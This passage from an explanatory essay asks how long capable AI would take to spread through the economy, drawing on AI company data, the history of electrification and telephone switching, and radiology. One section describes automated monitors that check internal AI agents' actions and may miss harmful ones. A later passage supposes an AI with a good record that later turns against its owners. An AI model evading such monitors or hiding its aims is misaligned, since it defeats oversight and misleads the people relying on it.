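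Cunningham and colleagues also separate narrow from broad capabilities. AI might become extremely good at making AI training more efficient while improving much less at other valuable work. Capability could then compound inside AI companies while the economy barely changed, much as Kokotajlo's argument requires. But skill at optimising training code doesn't automatically bring skill at politics, war or persuasion. For this loop to lead to the point of no return, the gains have to spread to dangerous abilities while leaving most ordinary work unaffected, at least for a while.

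Wider adoption could also affect the loop. If progress needs more chips and data, greater economic output could pay for them. The research route is fully independent of adoption only if better software can make up for whatever the rest of the economy doesn't supply.

### Measurements from inside AI companies

AI companies published much more evidence about automated research in 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes Anthropic's own index, which uses Epoch AI's scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Anthropic rated Claude as "leading" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated closely in more than 90% of the work, but no measured area was fully autonomous.

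The index is good evidence that adoption inside an AI company can be very fast, but it measures shares of work, which don't translate directly into speed. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. If Claude also saved a quarter of the time on the roughly 64% where it only collaborated, research would go about 1.7 times as fast, and if it saved half, about 2.4 times.

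Anthropic's own judgement is consistent with the lower figures. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in its August Risk Report, the company considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not twice as fast. This addresses speed more directly than the index does, but it still relies on the company's estimate of how fast its research would have gone without AI, which nobody can observe.

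One reason for the difference is that speeding up one step creates a backlog at another. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review has become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude produces more code. Another possible reason is that AI takes the easier tasks. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. A robot that can reach only the low branches may pick a large share of the harvest and still leave all the high apples to people.

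Willison (2026) describes a chart in which the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $150 by June and roughly $600 by late August. Willison guesses that the jump came when staff gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. If so, a single new model led researchers to spend about four times as much within weeks, without a long period of reorganisation. The chart doesn't show how much useful research this spending produced.

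These measurements support the claim that AI companies can adopt AI far faster than the rest of the economy. They are also some evidence against Erdil's view that AI research would be about as hard to automate as other remote work, although the tasks people still do may make up much of a researcher's job. The claim that research automation will make capability accelerate by itself doesn't yet have comparable support.

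### Whether people can intervene until AI is widely used

A newsletter writer who summarised Barnett's 2021 essay defended the impact date for a different reason. People seemed able to intervene until AI was having wide effects, so the writer considered that date the relevant one for decisions. The writer acknowledged that deployment lag might seem irrelevant if the development of AGI is what matters. The writer also allowed for an exception if AI improved itself so quickly that it achieved its goals almost at once, but found no argument for this scenario obviously right.

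The reply works well for harms that come from use. If AI tutors or medical systems cause damage, governments can restrict them before most schools and hospitals adopt them. The reply is weaker for systems that do research inside the companies that built them, where the ability to intervene depends mainly on what the company and outside observers can detect.

Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its main internal platform in August. An automated monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions and blocked roughly 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases a week reached a person. These figures show that the company can still stop individual actions, but not how many harmful actions the monitors missed. Almost all of the checking is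 also automated. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees'. If the evaluators find problems and somebody acts on them, this could allow intervention long before wide use.

Which date matters also depends on the decision. A government planning for unemployment needs to know when AI will do a large share of jobs, which depends heavily on deployment lag. A government deciding when to require outside inspection of AI companies needs an earlier date, because the inspectors have to be in place before the systems they are meant to inspect. One reader of Kokotajlo's essay forecast the two kinds of event separately, thinking it about 80% likely that language models would *not* push annual growth above 20% within ten years, but also about 80% likely that risks from AI persuasion would materialise in that time, for instance by influencing major political outcomes.

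## Whether the adoption times of past technologies apply to AI

Forecasters who expect a lag of a decade or more mostly argue from history. Hanson, Cowen, and Narayanan and Kapoor all compare AI with electricity, which took about forty years to change American factories. How far the comparison applies depends on why that change took so long and whether AI has to go through the same steps.

### Electric motors in factories

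*The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) sought to explain why computers had not yet raised measured productivity by pointing out that the benefits of electricity had also been slow to arrive. Edison and Swan introduced the carbon-filament lamp in 1879, and Edison's first generating stations opened in New York and London in 1882. Yet in 1900, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, only 3% of homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach half.

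*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes what the motors replaced. A typical factory had one steam engine or water wheel, which turned a metal shaft about three inches thick. The shaft hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor, and leather belts carried its motion down to rows of machines below. The shaft turned all day, however few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory. Because every machine had to be linked to the same engine, owners built factories with several floors around it, according to History News Network's retelling of David's argument.

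The first factories to electrify replaced the engine and kept everything else. In 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the shafts of a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut. The motor let the mill draw power from a dam upriver, but work on the factory floor didn't change. Engineers then divided machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft, so that a group could stop when nobody needed it. Finally, they gave every machine its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive.

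Unit drive eliminated the heavy overhead shafts, so a factory could be a light, single-storey structure with machines placed in the order in which materials passed through them. According to *New Technologies Take Time to Reach the Productivity Stats*, a blog post that summarises David, swapping the engine for a motor had brought almost no measurable gain, and the real improvement came from this redesign. But the redesign often required a new building, so firms whose old buildings were still usable had good reason to wait. Some older plants were still turning their shafts with electric motors in the 1960s.

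By 1929 electric motors supplied about 78% of the power for machinery. Output per hour in US manufacturing grew by 1.3% a year before 1919 and by 3.1% a year afterwards. In the 1920s it rose by 72%, while manufacturers used 5% fewer hours of labour and only 8% more capital. Devine attributes part of this growth to electricity, based on the timing and on what engineers and factory owners wrote during the change. That evidence can't separate the effect of the motors from the effects of other factory improvements in the 1920s. Even if electricity caused all of this growth, output per hour in this one sector grew by less than 6% a year in its best decade.

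Electricity's share of factory power followed a logistic curve. A curve that passes through 5% in 1900 and 50% in 1920 reaches 79% in 1929, almost exactly the recorded share. On that curve, electricity took about 30 years to go from 10% to 90% of factory power. If AI spread that slowly, it would have to multiply world output about 145-fold for growth to peak at 20% a year.

David compared the computer in 1990 with electricity in 1900 because the microprocessor in 1990 was about as old as the electric lamp had been in 1900. US productivity growth did pick up later in the 1990s. Sceptics have argued that electrification and computerisation had little in common, but a later paper, *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*, defends David's comparison.

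### Telephone switching at AT&T

Some of the thousands of firms involved in electrification may have been badly run or short of money, but the American telephone company AT&T, the country's largest firm for most of the 20th century, also took decades to automate the connecting of calls. Operators who did this by hand at a switchboard once made up more than half of its workforce. Inventors had developed a mechanical alternative in the 1880s, but AT&T began to install it widely only in the late 1910s and didn't finish until nearly a century after the invention, according to *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024).

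AT&T's managers knew about the automatic telephone switch early on. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, its inventor, Almon Strowger, offered it to AT&T's Bell companies, which did not reply. Their managers thought human operators were more flexible and gave better service, and they disliked making customers dial numbers themselves. For years they used automatic switches only in small markets, as a stopgap until a market grew large enough to justify hiring an operator.

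Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the delay to how much of AT&T's business depended on operators. Call switching affected nearly every other activity at the company, because AT&T had built its whole production system around people at switchboards. Customers who were used to asking an operator for a connection now needed a telephone with a dial, a number to dial and instructions for dialing it. The new machines also had to exchange calls with offices where operators still connected them by hand. Automation began only after AT&T had adapted the firm and the technology to each other.

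Adoption was still slow after that. Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Answering the Call of Automation*, report that AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switching in over half of the US network between 1920 and 1940. They call this one of the largest automation investments in modern history.

The thirty years before the late 1910s are weak evidence for a deployment lag, since managers had reason to think automatic telephone switches did the job worse than human operators. The next twenty years are better evidence, because AT&T took that long to convert about half of its network even though it had a working system, the money to install it and a large wage bill to cut.

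### Why measured gains come late

Reorganisation can also make the benefits of a technology show up late in the statistics. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology has to invest in new processes, training and ways of organising work. National accounts record most of the cost of this investment, such as wages, but miss much of the know-how it creates.

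Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm's 100 workers produce goods worth 100 a year, and ten of them spend a year redesigning the firm's work around AI. That year the firm makes goods worth 90 with the same 100 workers, so its measured productivity falls by 10%. If the redesign is worth what it cost, the firm has also produced know-how worth 10, and its true productivity hasn't changed. When the ten go back to their usual work, the redesigned firm makes goods worth 115. Measured productivity now overstates the improvement, because statisticians count the extra goods but not the know-how that helps to produce them. On a chart, the measured figure dips and then climbs past its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

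This affects impact dates based on productivity or economic growth, but not dates based on the share of work that AI does. It also means that flat productivity figures are poor evidence that AI is having no effect. They are equally poor evidence of a coming boom, because a useless technology would produce flat figures too. To tell the two apart, economists need direct evidence that firms are reorganising.

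Electrification fits the pattern less well than it first seems to. Output per unit of capital in US manufacturing halved between 1879 and 1919, then rose by about half in the 1920s. But about three-fifths of the fall came before 1900, when electric motors drove less than 5% of machinery, so investment in electricity can't explain most of it. Output per hour never fell from one figure to the next, though the figures are about ten years apart.

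### How long technologies took to reach other countries

Individual cases may be unusual, so some economists have measured adoption across many technologies at once. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. The technologies include ships, railways, telephones, electricity, cars, steelmaking, personal computers and the internet. The paper defines the adoption lag as the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a country.

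They estimate the adoption date from the shape of each country's usage curve. In their model, producers in a country gradually take up new versions of a technology. Each new version adds less than the one before, so usage rises steeply at first and then flattens. If usage is still rising steeply in one country when it has flattened in another, the first country probably started later. The estimate doesn't depend on how much of the technology a country uses.

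The average lag was 47 years and the median 35. The published version, *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn 2010), gave an average of 45. Later studies with more technologies found similar averages. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) found 42 years for 25 technologies, and *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo 2026) found 41 years for 31. The table compares the 2008 estimates with those from 2026. The US figures come from subtracting the American lead over the average country in the 2008 study.

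| Technology | Year of invention used | Average lag, 2008 study | US lag, 2008 study | Average lag, 2026 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 118 | 25 | 119 |
| Passenger railways | 1825 | 101 | 57 | 78 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 54 | 2 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 57 | 20 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 46 | 15 | 39 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 8 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
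| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | – | – | 2 |

The average of 47 years is a poor estimate of AI's deployment lag. The many poor countries in it raise the average, and the technologies reached the United States much sooner. But it measures only the time until a country starts to use a technology, which can be long before the technology changes its economy. Electricity's estimated adoption date in the United States is around 1902, when electric motors drove only about a twentieth of factory machinery. It took another two decades for them to drive half of it.

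Comin and Hobijn also found that lags had become much shorter. A technology invented ten years later than another took 4.3 fewer years to reach countries, on average. Lags shortened at almost the same rate before and after 1950, so the trend started long before the internet.

### Technologies and countries missing from the data

Part of this acceleration comes from how Comin and Hobijn built their sample. They included a country only if it had more than ten years of data on a technology, and their data end in 2003. This excludes countries that began using the internet after about 1993, so the sample can't include internet lags much longer than ten years. The longest are about 11 years. The same rule allowed steamship lags of almost two centuries.

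This problem affects the United States less, because it usually adopted early and has long records. Its lags were 25 to 57 years for the technologies dated before 1850, and 3 to 10 years for those dated 1950 or later. The acceleration is therefore real, but the average across countries probably exaggerates it.

The studies also leave out technologies that failed. Fink and colleagues deliberately chose major technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted. For someone judging a new invention, this makes the lags too short, because many inventions never spread at all. This bias matters less for AI that can do most jobs, because forecasters who date its impact already assume that it works and that people would want it. Historical essays may instead be biased toward long lags. Economists study electricity partly because its slow payoff was a puzzle, and they have less to explain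 about a technology that spread in five years without trouble.

Genetically modified cotton spread quickly once farmers could buy it. It covered 80% of cotton land in the United States in roughly ten years and in South Africa in five, according to the *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. Farmers could sow the new seed in fields they already had. But genetically modified crops take 16.5 years on average to get from discovery to regulatory approval. If cotton took the average time, it reached 80% of cotton land in the United States about 26 years after discovery.

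### Where the clock starts

Electricity's adoption time also depends on the starting date. Edison's company first sold electric power in 1882, and factories probably first used it to drive machines in 1883. Frank Sprague introduced the first reliable and efficient motors of more than one horsepower in 1885. Electricity became cheaper than steam for large factories later still. In 1891 the engineer Louis Bell reported that it was usually cheaper for small users, but that large factories generally still saved money by using steam.

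| Starting point | Years until motors drove half of factory machinery (about 1920) | Years until they drove 78% (1929) |
|---|---|---|
| Electric lamp, 1879 | 41 | 50 |
| First sale of electric power, 1882 | 38 | 47 |
| Reliable larger motors, 1885 | 35 | 44 |
| Cheaper than steam in large factories, after 1891 | under 29 | under 38 |
| Under 5% of factory power, 1900 | 20 | 29 |

The same history therefore supports a lag of 20 years or of 50. Many forecasts count AI as capable only once it matches people on cost, as in the survey by Karger and colleagues, so the closest match to their capability date is the point at which motors could do a large factory's work as cheaply as steam. From that point, electricity took less than 29 years to reach half of factory power. Adding the familiar forty years to a date when AI can do most jobs counts at least a decade of development twice.

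Choosing a starting date for AI is even harder. A reader of a historical essay about AI asked which invention corresponded to the steam engine, and suggested ChatGPT, deep learning and the digital computer, among others. If ChatGPT, released in 2022, is the counterpart of the electric lamp, a 41-year wait ends in 2063. The wait ends in 2053 if the counterpart is AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that set off the deep-learning boom, and it ended in the 1980s if the counterpart is the first electronic computers of the 1940s.

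The cross-country studies have the same problem. Fink and colleagues measure 4G's lag from 2009, when a network opened to paying customers in Norway, and find an average of two years. They measure the electric car's lag from 1973, when General Motors developed a prototype, and find an average of 37 years. Mobile networks probably did spread faster than electric cars, but some of the difference arises because only the electric car's lag includes time in the laboratory.

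### Technologies that replace workers

In a 2024 essay, Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, guessed that the transition to AI would take decades, basing this largely on the history of steam power. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of mines. Factories took more than fifty years to use engines widely, steamships and locomotives arrived after about a century, and farmers were still ploughing with horses after two hundred years. Railways at first increased the number of horses, because goods still had to get from the station to farms and houses.

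Most of the delays in Crawford's account come from what steam engines could not yet do. Newcomen's engine moved back and forth, so it could work a pump but couldn't smoothly turn a wheel. It burned so much fuel that it paid mainly where coal was cheap, and even James Watt's improved engine was too heavy for a locomotive. Farms had to wait for the internal combustion engine. Crawford described the AI of 2024 as having little memory and little ability to plan or check facts. His estimate of decades, like Hanson's, therefore includes time to fix these problems.

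Another objection, from a commenter on the essay, is that technologies that assist workers spread slowly, because each worker has to learn to use them, but a technology that replaces workers can spread almost at once. Artists may spend decades mastering digital illustration tools, while their employers could replace them within minutes of an upgrade to an image generator. The commenter himself had been asking artists about decorated initial letters for his website, which he expected to cost thousands of dollars and take months. When image generators became good enough, he dropped the plan for good that night.

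AT&T's experience shows that a technology can replace workers and still spread slowly. Mechanical switching was designed to do the operators' work without them, yet it took about twenty years to reach half of the network. Replacing the operators also changed what customers, equipment and other departments had to do. The commenter could switch overnight because nothing else had to change. He could put a generated image on the same web page as an artist's, he had no staff to dismiss, and if an image was bad he could just generate another.

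Adoption speed seems to depend more on how much has to change around the worker than on whether the technology assists or replaces them. Factories adopted unit drive slowly because it worked best in a new building, while farmers adopted the cotton seed quickly because they could plant it in their existing fields. AI that could read the same documents and answer the same emails as the person it replaced would be more like the seed. The history of past technologies can't show whether AI could do that in most jobs.

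### The range that history supports

Extending the straight-line trend from Comin and Hobijn to AI gives an impossible result. On that trend, a technology invented in 2022 would arrive about 17 years faster than the internet did. The internet took only eight years, so the technology would arrive nine years before it was invented. Comin and Hobijn recognised that the trend could not continue indefinitely.

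Fink and colleagues fit a curve in which the lag shrinks by about the same percentage with each later year of invention, so it can never fall below zero. For a technology invented in 2022, the curve gives a typical lag of about 8 years worldwide. The separate curve for advanced economies gives about 10 years. These countries have nearly always adopted technologies first, so the longer lag shows how unreliable such extrapolations are. A curve fitted only to technologies invented after 1990 gives less than two years, but it is based on just three technologies, all of them generations of mobile network.

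According to WIPO, ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release, because it could use the existing internet. The first stage of adoption, in which a technology reaches a country, therefore takes almost no time for generative AI. The uncertainty is how long intensive use will take to develop.

There is much less evidence on that stage. Fink and colleagues measure how intensively countries use each technology relative to the average for advanced economies. This shows poor countries catching up in their use of mobile networks, but it can't show whether rich countries now reach intensive use sooner than they used to. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that differences between countries in their use of a technology shrank by about 4% a year on average, and three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925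 as for older ones. That suggests the spread of intensive use has sped up too, at least among countries that are catching up.

The individual cases show no such speed-up. Electric motors took about 20 years to go from under 5% of factory power to half, and mechanical switching took about 20 years to reach half of AT&T's network. Alexander's estimate for the personal computer, which came half a century later, is also about 20 years. Three cases with different end points can't show that adoption time is constant, but they are a reason not to assume that intensive use has sped up as much as first use.

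If this stage hasn't become any shorter since electrification, AI would take about 20 years to go from doing 5% of the work to doing 50%. If the stage has shortened as fast as arrival lags have in advanced economies, a technology invented in 2022 would take about 8 years, or about 4 at the faster worldwide rate. The historical record therefore supports a range of roughly 4 to 20 years. If adoption followed a symmetrical curve, going from 5% to 95% would take about twice as long, or 8 to 40 years.

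These figures count from the start of serious use. If AI is doing a twentieth of the work when it becomes able to do most of it, the full 4 to 20 years is still ahead. If it is doing a fifth by then and adoption follows a logistic curve, more than half of that period has passed and about 2 to 9 years remain. History gives little support for a lag of several decades before AI does half of the work, unless the count starts well before AI is able to do it.

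## Whether capable AI could be put to work without a long adoption period

The historical estimate of 4 to 20 years is based on the assumption that employers have to change how they work before they benefit from a new technology. Forecasters with the lowest estimates think AI could avoid most of that delay. An AI that served as a drop-in remote worker would learn its job as a new employee does, and firms regularly hire people without changing how they work. For this reason, one of Barnett's readers expected such an AI to find work within weeks.

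The argument has four premises:

- AI can do the whole job, including the parts that nobody thinks to put in a test.
- It learns what a new employee would learn about the particular firm.
- Employers can tell that it works.
- It costs less than the person who does the job now.

When a premise doesn't hold, the firm has to compensate by dividing the job differently, writing down its procedures, checking the output or waiting for the price to fall. An adoption period consists largely of these steps.

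### Missing capability or slow diffusion

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, accepts the new-employee argument and concludes from it that AI is not yet capable. He reasons that capable AI would spread almost at once, and AI has not spread far outside coding. By the time he wrote *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he had spent over a hundred hours building small AI tools to help produce his podcast. He concluded that large companies weren't transforming their work with AI because it was hard to get humanlike labour out of the models, not because their managers were stodgy. Six months later, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he called blaming slow diffusion "cope", an excuse for what the models could not do.

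Patel's main evidence was revenue. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he thought firms would gladly spend trillions on AI that could do the same work. He put AI companies' actual revenue four orders of magnitude lower. Three is probably closer, since Anthropic alone was earning about $10 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the gap is still very large. However, revenue would also be low if the models could do the work and firms had not yet adopted them. The gap supports Patel only if capable AI would spread quickly, which is the point in dispute.

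On the opposite reading, firms leave useful capability idle because they haven't given AI the data, procedures and permissions it needs. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought that missing context and trouble with specific tasks, such as operating a computer, limited AI's use outside coding more than a lack of intelligence did. He expected people could solve much of this quickly if they put in the work. But trouble with such tasks is also a lack of capability, because an AI that can't reliably operate a computer can't do most office jobs.

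Large firms adopt Claude Code months later than start-ups, which is cleaner evidence of deployment lag. Amodei told Patel that a developer at a large company can set up the tool just as easily, but the company's leaders have to justify spending perhaps $50 million, explain the decision to managers two levels down, and plan how to introduce the tool to 3,000 developers. Both kinds of firm can buy the same product, so a difference in capability can't explain the delay, though the delay is short.

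The two men disagreed less than the word "cope" suggests. Amodei said he didn't believe AI was basically at AGI already, and that everyone in Washington would know if it were. So both think AI still lacks some of the capability it needs to do whole jobs. They disagree about how much delay would remain once AI had that capability. Amodei said he could stretch his estimate of a year or two to five years, though he was sceptical of that.

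Two forecasts can give the same impact date with very different lags. Suppose two forecasters both expect AI to be doing half of office work in 2040. One thinks the main obstacle is missing capability, and expects AI to be able to do the work in 2038, with a lag of two years. The other thinks the main obstacle is slow diffusion, and expects capability in 2030, with a lag of ten years. If a company released a system in 2030 that could do the work, the first forecaster should move the impact date from 2040 to 2032, while the second should leave it at 2040.

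Combining the capability date from one forecast with the lag from the other can give a badly wrong result. The early date with the short lag gives 2032, and the late date with the long lag gives 2048. Each forecaster's numbers depend on a particular explanation of today's slow uptake, so the 2032 result leaves that uptake unexplained and the 2048 result accounts for it twice.

### Reliability where little stands in the way

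One way to separate the two readings is to look at people who face few barriers to using AI. OpenAI's researchers have the newest models, a large budget and strong reasons to delegate work to them. If these researchers still have to help the AI, slow procurement can't be the cause.

Researchers still have to help AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, over six months, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. This figure excludes failed tasks, so agents completed fewer than half of all such tasks correctly without help. If they hypothetically succeeded at 70% of the tasks, the share was below 35%. High-level planning was also only a minimal part of researchers' use of the agents.

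But people sometimes intervene when the AI hasn't failed, just as managers answer a new employee's questions or change their minds during a day-long task. OpenAI, which used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes, reports that success rates generally rose between January and July. The figures support Patel's view that capability was still missing in mid-2026, but they can't show how much of the help a good human assistant would also have needed.

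METR's time horizons show the same problem in a more controlled setting. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, at which the model succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is far shorter. If it is a fifth as long, a model that completes half of ten-hour tasks would complete 80% of two-hour tasks. METR fits a logistic curve to success rates against the logarithm of task length, and on that curve the same model would reach 99% only on tasks of about three minutes. That last figure extrapolates well beyond the range where such tests are informative. Still, an employer who wants to leave a system unsupervised cares more about the task lengths at which it is highly reliable than about the 50% horizon that usually makes the news.

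The best evidence that capable AI could be put to work quickly comes from Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he supervised AI agents that translated 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. He estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

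Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the translation and at least two others checked it for faults without seeing the first copy's reasoning. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, the agents produced a full translation in about two days and spent about 12 hours fixing the errors that stopped it from compiling. They spent much of the remaining time making the program pass its tests. Sumner accepted the new version once it passed every test on every platform. His team later found and fixed 19 faults that the translation had introduced. Willison found signs of the Rust code in his own copy of Claude Code and concluded that the code was running on millions of devices.

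This impressive result goes well beyond the few hours of work in OpenAI's figures, but the task suited AI unusually well. Bun already had tests that made over a million checks and worked whatever language the program was in, so the agents could check their own work. Sumner had written the first version of Bun. He spent about three hours settling the translation rules with Claude, tried them on three files, and then watched the agents for most of the 11 days. When they began overwriting each other's work, he had the instructions changed.

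Sumner also works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased Claude model. He didn't need approval to buy it, and his employer gains when the model looks good. The project is therefore strong evidence of what AI can do when an expert directs it on a task with clear tests, but weak evidence of how an ordinary firm would fill an ordinary job with AI.

### Learning how a firm works

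Patel thinks AI is weakest at learning on the job. In his December essay, he recalls a dinner at which a biologist said her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that a model could easily be trained to do it. Patel argues that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training process for each small part of their job. The next laboratory prepares its slides differently, and next week the same biologist will have a different small problem.

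He raised a similar example with Amodei. His video editors spend months learning what he and his audience like. A language model might do a seven-out-of-ten job of choosing clips from a transcript, but he can't coach it to an eight over the following weeks as he could a person. Amodei replied that an AI could look through the past interviews and their edit history, ask the staff questions, and work from that. The text a model can consider at once may amount to days or weeks of human reading. Amodei added that people who used Claude Code rarely complained that it hadn't worked at the company for a year.

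Patel thought code was a special case because the files record most of what a newcomer has to learn. This is a good objection, and it fits the Bun project, where everything the agents had to reproduce was in the old code and its tests. But much of the knowledge in a firm isn't written down. As Second Thoughts explains in its analysis of Narayanan and Kapoor, this includes the details of "how we do things here", which an AI would need in each workplace.

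Some evidence suggests that AI can learn a company's local details when it has access to them. OpenAI employees reported that coding agents were very good at solving problems with the company's internal research systems. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers with such problems saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI calls these reports anecdotal, and its internal systems are mostly code.

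Amodei guessed that AI would take one to three years to match an editor who had worked for Patel for six months. Patel expects AI companies to make early progress on *continual learning*, a model's ability to keep learning from its work after training, but thinks reaching the human level may take another five to ten years. Firms that don't wait for it have to write down their unwritten rules and keep correcting the AI's work, which is much of what they did for earlier software. Second Thoughts raises the possibility that AI might instead adapt itself to the job. It could, for example, interview the staff and write the manual. Even then, a firm would have to open its records and its employees would have to cooperate, which they may not want to do if they expect to lose their jobs.

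### Whether employers can tell that it works

Barnett argues that large firms would want a long record of success before appointing an AI chief executive. The critic who answered him distinguished between whether AI will be able to do the job as well as a person and whether people will believe that it can. Barnett's argument is about the second question, trust, so someone can accept it without changing their estimate of when AI will be able to do the job.

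How long an AI takes to build a track record depends on the job. Suppose an employer wants to be 95% confident that an AI makes a serious mistake in fewer than one in 1,000 decisions. The AI then has to make about 3,000 decisions in a row without a serious mistake. A system that answers customers' emails might do that in a day. If a chief executive makes ten major decisions a year, one AI chief executive would need 300 years. A hundred of them would need three years, plus the time it takes to find out whether the decisions were good, and companies would have to appoint them before they had that track record.

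Patel observes that a firm can hire another copy of a model it has already vetted. This can speed adoption because each new copy shares the record of all the others, an advantage no human applicant has. But the copies share their faults too, so a rare failure could affect every firm that uses the model. AI companies also replace their models every few months, and customers then have to decide how much of the old record applies to the new model.

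A good record can also mislead. The critic counted an AI that performed well as doing the job well, even if it later turned against its owners. That definition is reasonable for forecasting capability, but an employer couldn't tell such an AI from a trustworthy one by its record up to that point. Firms and regulators who worry about this would want other evidence, such as a reliable way to inspect what a model is trying to do, and no number of successful decisions would fully replace it.

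The premise about trust therefore holds best for routine office work with quick and visible results. It fails for jobs in which mistakes are rare, serious and slow to appear. The comparison with a skilled immigrant, which Patel borrows from the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, has the same limit. An immigrant may start work as a programmer next month but usually needs a licence to work as a surgeon.

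### What AI labour costs

The new-employee argument holds only if AI is cheaper than people when it becomes capable, or soon afterwards. *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab Or In The Field?*, an essay from 2023, calls an AI worker that costs $1,000 an hour a laboratory curiosity and one that costs $1 an hour profoundly transformative. At the time, cheaper chips and better algorithms were together cutting the cost of a given level of AI about tenfold every two years, and at that rate the fall from $1,000 to $1 would take six years. Forecasters who count AI as capable only once it matches people on cost, as Karger and colleagues did, should count at least part of that wait as time before AI becomes capable.

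Recent figures are less extreme, but they show that useful AI can still be expensive. By August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher was spending about $600 a day on AI. Over 250 working days, that comes to about $150,000, as much as many professionals earn. According to OpenAI, researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, or more than $1.75 million a year. OpenAI's own costs may be lower, and AI researchers' time is exceptionally valuable. A firm whose staff earn $60,000 a year would not spend this much to save part of their time.

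The Bun translation was much cheaper for what it produced. Not counting Sumner's own time, the AI cost about $165,000 at customer prices, or $55,000 for each of the three years of engineering he thought the work would otherwise have taken. He says the team would never have spent those years on a translation and would have gone on fixing faults one at a time. Cheap AI labour can add a lot of output in this way before it takes over any existing job, so a milestone about jobs could come later than one about output.

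### Radiology since 2016

The longest test of these premises comes from radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10%. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, and employers had 7,469 vacancies for them in May 2026.

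Hinton's prediction about AI itself was much better. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a free model from 2017 that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of certified radiologists. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reported that the US regulator had approved 1,357 medical devices that used AI, 1,041 of them for radiology. Smithsonian magazine's *How AI will reshape radiology* credits Hinton with foreseeing that AI would match or exceed physicians' performance. In 2025 Hinton explained that he had been speaking only about analysing images.

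The first reason radiologists still have jobs is that most of their work isn't interpreting images. Interpretation takes up just 36% of their time, according to Slashdot's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*, a summary of Mousa's figures. The rest includes talking to patients, teaching and administration. Caseloads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025. If AI had taken over all the interpreting without using any staff time, and the other work had grown in line with caseloads, hospitals would still have needed 80% as many radiologists as in 2018 (0.64 × 1.25).

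In practice AI hasn't taken over the interpreting either. Models can lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy when they move to a different hospital. A practitioner quoted in the 2023 essay said that every hospital was "a snowflake" and guarded its data closely. The two readings overlap here. The tools lack the capability to work well in an unfamiliar hospital, partly because hospitals don't give developers the data that would improve it. Either better algorithms or wider access to data might solve the problem, so forecasters can't assign the delay wholly to one cause.

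Some of the delay looks like slow diffusion. According to Slashdot's summary, only 48% of radiologists used AI at all, even though the regulator had approved more than 700 radiology models by then. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Mitchell Katz, the head of New York City's public hospitals, has said that AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" now. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* disputes this, saying AI isn't ready to replace them at any meaningful scale. Both Katz and radiologists have an interest in this dispute, because replacing radiologists would save his hospitals money and eliminate radiologists' jobs.

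A radiologist told Issue Number One for *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026) that AI in healthcare was closer to where driverless cars were in 2010 than to where they are now. He said those early cars needed twice as many people as an ordinary car. If he is right, radiology still mainly lacks working products.

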